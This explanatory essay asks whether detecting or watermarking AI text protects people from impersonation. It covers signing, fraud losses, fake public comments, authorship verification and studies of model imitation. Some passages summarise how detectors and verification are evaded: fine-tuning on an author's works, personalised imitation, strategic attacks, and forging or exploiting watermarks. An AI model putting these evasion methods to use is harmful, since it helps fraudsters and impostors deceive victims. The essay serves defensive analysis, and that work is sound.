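Institutions can sign the texts they want people to trust, instead of marking AI text. For example, a ministry's software runs a statement through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter produces a completely different string. The software then uses the ministry's private key to create a signature for the string. A reader's software computes the hash again and checks the signature against it with the ministry's public key. If the check succeeds, someone with the private key signed exactly this text.

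Signing avoids the main weakness of watermarks, because an evader who removes the signature from a real statement gains only an unsigned statement. A forger cannot sign a false statement without the key. Signing also works for texts of any length, including a one-sentence warning too short to watermark. Puccetti recommends signed metadata for sensitive documents such as AI-written medical reports, where knowing the exact version matters more than having a mark that survives edits.

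Signatures have practical drawbacks. A two-sentence quotation will not match the signature for the whole statement, and most messaging apps and websites discard metadata when people paste text. Readers would also have to notice that a signature was missing, which is unlikely while most genuine text has none. For now, looking up a statement on the ministry's website gives much of the same protection, as long as the site is secure and the ministry posts every statement there.

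A signature proves who issued a text, but not that a person wrote it. A newspaper can sign an article that a model drafted, and a student can sign a model's essay. To prove human authorship, the student would need evidence of how the essay was written, such as a supervised exam or a record of drafts and keystrokes. Such a record is weaker evidence than supervision, because the student could slowly retype a model's essay and make a few changes. Recording every keystroke would also intrude on honest students, and those who write on paper would have no keystroke record to show.

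If readers came to expect proof of origin, people without an institution behind them could be at a disadvantage. But anonymous writers would not necessarily have to identify themselves. A blogger could sign every post with the same key without revealing a name. Readers could confirm that a new post came from the same source as the earlier ones, but not whether that source was a person or a model.

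## Can detecting AI text protect people from impersonation?

AI detection protects people from impersonation only a little, because a detector estimates whether a model wrote a message, not whether the named sender sent it. It may flag a message that a colleague wrote with AI, and miss one that a fraudster typed by hand in the colleague's name.

Suppose a company's staff receive 10,000 messages in colleagues' names in a month, and 10 of them are fraudulent. A model wrote 3,000 of the genuine messages and 8 of the fraudulent ones. A perfect detector of AI text would flag 3,008 messages and miss the two fraudulent messages that people wrote. One in 376 flagged messages would be fraudulent.

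People impersonated others in writing long before chatbots, and a perfect AI detector would have labelled their messages human. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes several murderers who used their victims' phones to text the victims' families or friends. Another murderer, Jamie Starbuck, killed his wife Debbie and then emailed her family and friends as her for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons and copied the habit, but forensic linguists found that he used them for a different grammatical purpose than she had.

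### Messages from a false colleague or official

*Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), an alert from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), traces one campaign back to 2023. Impostors posed as White House, cabinet and state officials and as members of Congress, and their targets included officials' relatives and acquaintances. An earlier FBI alert reports that the impostors sent texts and AI-generated voice messages to build rapport before trying to get into people's accounts. According to Biometric Update's *AI impersonation attacks against US officials growing more sophisticated, FBI warns*, the first message often mentions an issue the target works on, and the impostor soon asks to move to an encrypted app.

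A text detector could have done little here. It cannot analyze voice messages, and in an end-to-end encrypted app it would have to run on the target's phone. The texts may also be too short to classify reliably.

A 60-word message asking a finance officer to pay a supplier into a new account has about 80 tokens, well below the 200 at which Bontcheva and colleagues require a watermark. If the provider watermarked it anyway and 65% of its tokens were green, it would score z = 2.7, short of the usual threshold of 4. A style detector would do no better. Even Pangram wrongly flagged about 2% of human-written reviews of under 50 words. At that rate, the company would wrongly flag about 140 of its 6,990 honest, human-written messages. It would also flag honest messages that were written by AI, so the finance officer could not decide whether to pay from a correct verdict of "AI" alone.

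IC3 lists $3 billion in 2025 losses from business email compromise, in which someone poses as an executive or supplier, or takes over their account, to obtain a payment. It lists another $797.9 million for government impersonation. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, received reports of $3.5 billion lost to impostor scams that year, nearly three times as much as in 2020. Some victims may have reported to both agencies, so adding the totals could count some losses twice.

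Nobody knows how much of this money criminals stole using AI-written text. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a summary of IC3's annual report, says that businesses linked just over $30 million, or about 1%, of their email-compromise losses to AI. This is a minimum, because victims often cannot tell whether AI was used. Even if the true share were far higher, AI detection would not be much more useful, because honest colleagues use the same models.

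### Comments, quotes and bylines

Public bodies that invite comments on proposed rules have received many under false names. Entangled Text's *AI software sent 85 fake letters opposing a California gas* (2026) summarises a San Francisco Chronicle investigation, which found that an AI software company had sent at least 85 comments opposing a plan to phase out gas water heaters in the Bay Area. Ten of the people named on the comments said they had not authorised them. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) describes a Bloomberg examination of nearly 12,000 comments supporting a proposed US rule on retirement savings, some of which were in the names of dead people.

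Faking public comments is older than chatbots. According to Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023), public relations firms working for telecom companies flooded a US regulator with comments in the names of invented and dead people during a dispute over net neutrality.

The Bay Area comments were form letters, so software could have grouped them by comparing their wording, without AI detection. If a model had written 85 different letters instead, a detector might have helped investigators find the batch. But the detector would also flag a resident who had asked a chatbot to help express a real objection. The agency would learn more by contacting the people named on the comments. If it reached 200 randomly chosen commenters out of 12,000 and 20 denied writing, it could estimate that 10% of the comments were unauthorised, give or take 4 percentage points.

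False comments may influence officials less than their number suggests. Marcum and Paine (2026), former federal employees who had to read and answer such comments, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that US law focuses on the substance of the arguments and does not require agencies to consider how many comments arrive. But high counts attract press coverage and can look like public support. The people impersonated are also wronged whether or not the rule changes.

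Publishers can also attribute false quotes to people. In June 2026, Techdirt carried a complaint from the EFF, a digital rights organisation, that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts within two months. A detector might have shown that a model wrote the articles, but a careful newspaper may also use a model to draft an article with genuine quotes. Readers could have discovered the problem by checking whether the experts worked at the EFF.

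To catch books sold under a false byline, an online bookshop also needs to know whether the writer named on the cover agreed to the listing, and the writer or the publisher can answer that. If the writer did not agree, the listing is false even if a person wrote every word of the book.

### Comparing a text with a person's own writing

Authorship verification comes closer to the right question than AI detection does. An analyst compares a disputed text with texts that one person certainly wrote, and judges whether the same person wrote both. The usual steps are these:

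1. The analyst gathers known texts, preferably of the same kind as the disputed one.
2. For some methods, software hides the topic by replacing nouns, verbs and other content words with labels for their part of speech. Function words and punctuation remain.
3. Software measures how similar the texts are. One simple method lists every sequence of nine characters in each text, then divides the number of sequences the texts share by the number in the shorter list. Other methods use a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers and measure the distance between the lists.
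4. The analyst compares the result with results for pairs of texts whose authorship is known.

The last step produces a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(result | same author) / P(result | different authors).

Suppose the result is ten times as likely if the authors are different than if they are the same. In a murder inquiry where the victim and someone else were equally likely to have written a message, this result raises the chance that the victim did not write it from 50% to 91%. In the company example, where one message in 1,000 is fraudulent, it raises the chance of fraud from 0.1% to only 1%. Verification is therefore much better suited to an investigation with few suspects than to screening everybody's messages.

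It also needs a fair amount of text. Zeng and Nini required at least 1,000 tokens from each author of text messages. For Twitter users, they compared 2,000 tokens of known writing with 500 tokens of disputed writing. The 60-word payment request is less than a fifth as long as that disputed sample. An investigator with months of messages from one impostor could combine them, but the finance officer has only one message.

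Longer texts still produce errors. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six neural networks on Amazon reviews of about 700 words. With the best network, the average distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between reviews by different people. The threshold that best separated the two kinds of pairs was 0.265. If the distances follow bell curves, that threshold would misjudge roughly one pair in ten. At that rate, the company's honest messages would cause about 1,000 false alarms a month.

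### How well models imitate one person

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, had models imitate 400 ordinary writers. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, and wrote its own version. A verification model then compared this version with the person's original, and GPTZero judged whether it was human-written. These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with and without the samples:

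| Kind of writing | Accepted as the same author, with samples | Without samples | Labelled human by GPTZero, with samples | Without samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 97% | 94% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Email | 96% | 86% | 54% | 1.9% |
| Online forums | 66% | 53% | 21% | 1.2% |
| Blogs | 21% | 10% | 19% | 0.8% |

The high figures for news and email mostly do not show successful imitation. The verification model accepted 86% of the emails even when Gemini had never seen the person's writing, probably because each pair of texts had the same content. The writing samples had a clearer effect on AI detection, as more than half of the imitated emails passed GPTZero. This result depends strongly on the model, since only 17% of GPT-4o's emails passed.

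Zeng and Nini tested established forensic methods, which are harder to fool. They had GPT-4o rewrite texts in the style of particular people, using approaches that ranged from a one-sentence request to detailed planning. Six verification methods mostly rejected the imitations, and the more elaborate approaches did not consistently work better. One method often gave inconclusive results, and the methods' results were least certain for emails, which matter most for business fraud.

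Two neural methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine writing by other people. Zeng and Nini found that the imitations had a more varied vocabulary than human texts, and suggested that these methods may partly be detecting AI text. If so, they might also reject a real message that its sender had polished with a model.

Newer models have not all done better. Gupta and Ishihara asked six models from late 2025 to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers chosen for their consistent styles. The models saw three of a reviewer's reviews at a time. Gemini 3 Pro's imitations fell within the same-author threshold 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5's 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast's 1.5%. The other three models' imitations never did. Gemini often copied, reusing 743 sentences word for word when given simple instructions and 690 when told not to copy. The reviewers repeated only 58 sentences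 between the two halves of their own reviews.

Copying could work well for a fraudster, even though it imitates style poorly. Someone who has stolen a manager's old emails can reuse real sentences, and a recipient who never saw the originals would not notice. More capable models have also appeared since these tests, and there are more powerful methods than prompting. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attacks fooled verification systems up to 78% of the time.

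All these tests measure whether software accepts an imitation, but a fraudster usually has to convince only one busy reader, who may never compare the message with anything else.

### Imitating a living author

Training a model on one author's work produces much closer imitations. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) mentions a fantasy novelist whose published book accidentally included a prompt asking an AI to emulate another writer's style.

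In their experiment, AI models and writers trained in leading American creative writing programmes wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of award-winning authors. When the models had only instructions and examples, 28 readers with the same training as the writers strongly preferred the human imitations. The researchers then trained versions of ChatGPT, each on the complete works of one of 30 authors. This time, the 28 readers chose the AI excerpt as closer to the author's style 74% of the time, and 516 general readers did so 80% of the time.

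The extra training also made the excerpts much harder to detect. Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models but only 3% of those from the specially trained models, while GPTZero's rate fell from 91% to zero. Neither detector flagged any human excerpt at the threshold used. Training a model and generating enough raw text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author.

An impostor might not be able to imitate a colleague the same way. Training on the cheapest author's work cost $25 at a price of $25 per million tokens, which implies that training processed nearly 900,000 tokens. Few employees have published that much writing, though a politician with years of speeches and posts may have. In the study, imitations were not noticeably better for authors with more text to train on, so less text might be enough.

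Imitation makes detection harder even when it is less thorough. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) tailored social media posts to particular groups and platforms. Three detectors caught an average of 72% of the well-tailored texts, compared with 80% of the others. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a feature that normally distinguishes human from AI text can reverse when a model imitates an individual. For example, human writing is usually less predictable than AI writing, but an imitation of an unusually formulaic author may be less predictable than the original. A detector could then rate the imitation as more human.

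Better detection would only partly help an author whose style is imitated. A novel in someone else's style normally carries the imitator's name, so an identity check would find nothing wrong. The imitated author objects to losing readers and to having their books used for training. Chakrabarty and colleagues present their results as evidence of how such training affects the market for the original books, one factor US courts weigh when deciding whether copying is fair use. A human imitator could also take readers away, but would struggle to match a price of $81.

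### Blaming others for a text, and disowning one's own

Marks that identify text as AI-generated can also mislead people about who is responsible for a text. Someone could forge a watermark to blame a company or one of its customers for abusive text, though attempts to forge SynthID-Text's watermark usually failed in tests.

An impostor may not need to forge a watermark. They can ask a chatbot that watermarks its output for an offensive statement and publish it under a politician's name. The chatbot company's detector would correctly find the watermark, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the politician had used the chatbot, even though neither the watermark nor the detector links the text to the politician.

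Gloaguen and colleagues note that the possibility of forgery could also help people evade accountability, since a company could claim that a genuine mark on harmful text was forged. Their statistical test might refute that claim, but it often needs thousands of tokens, and many harmful messages are short.

People can also disown their own words by blaming AI. Suppose an executive writes an insulting email, it leaks, and the executive claims that an AI made it up. If the executive had used Claude to polish the email, a positive watermark test would seem to support the false denial. If the test found no watermark, the executive could blame a model that doesn't use one. Even if a style detector classified the email as human-written, that would not show which person wrote it. The mail server's records and the recipients' copies would be much better evidence.

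An AI mark can also cast doubt on honest messages. Techdirt argued in August 2026 that the EU's marking rules will burden people who use AI properly the most. Colleagues who treat AI text as a sign of fraud could suspect an employee who relies on a model to write in a second language.

### Checking the sender instead of the prose

Email systems can check a message's sender without analysing its wording. Under the DKIM standard, the sending organisation's mail server adds a digital signature of the kind described earlier to each message, and the receiving server checks it. Another standard, DMARC, lets the organisation tell other servers to reject messages that use its address but fail such checks. A DKIM signature could also help settle the dispute over the leaked email, because it can show that the company's server sent that text.

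A valid signature does not prove that the right person sent the message. A fraudster can register an address that differs from the company's by one letter and send validly signed messages from it, or take over a real account. FBI and CISA (2026) warn that hackers linked to Russian intelligence have broken into thousands of individual accounts on messaging apps. The hackers could then write to the victims' contacts from those accounts without breaking the apps' encryption.

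The finance officer therefore needs to confirm a new bank account through another channel. SecureWorld recommends this for large transfers, but warns that fraudsters now follow up their emails with calls in a cloned voice. It no longer considers it reliable to recognise a voice or even to call back a known number. Calling a number from the company's own records is still safer than trusting an incoming call, because the fraudster would have to control that number too. Requiring a second employee to approve any change of bank details adds protection that does not depend on recognising anyone's voice or style.

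Patterns across accounts and payments can reveal fraud that no single message shows. A bank can pause an unusually large first payment to a new account, and an agency can notice that one company submitted dozens of comments in different people's names. SecureWorld describes an FBI operation that contacts people who are losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud. In 2025 it notified 3,780 victims, 78% of whom did not know they were being defrauded. The FBI estimates that this prevented $225.8 million in losses, or about $60,000 per person. The estimate does not come from a controlled trial, but it is far larger than the email losses that businesses traced to AI.

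Organisations also have to help people recognise their real messages. Melear (2026), in *Scammers are making the government harder to trust*, argues that impersonation has made it difficult for US agencies to convince people that their calls and texts are genuine. A clear rule about how an agency makes contact can help people recognise real messages and reject false ones. Scammers have impersonated IC3 itself, and the centre now states on its website that it will never directly contact anyone for information or money. Anyone who knows this can reject a message from a false IC3 agent, however well it is written.
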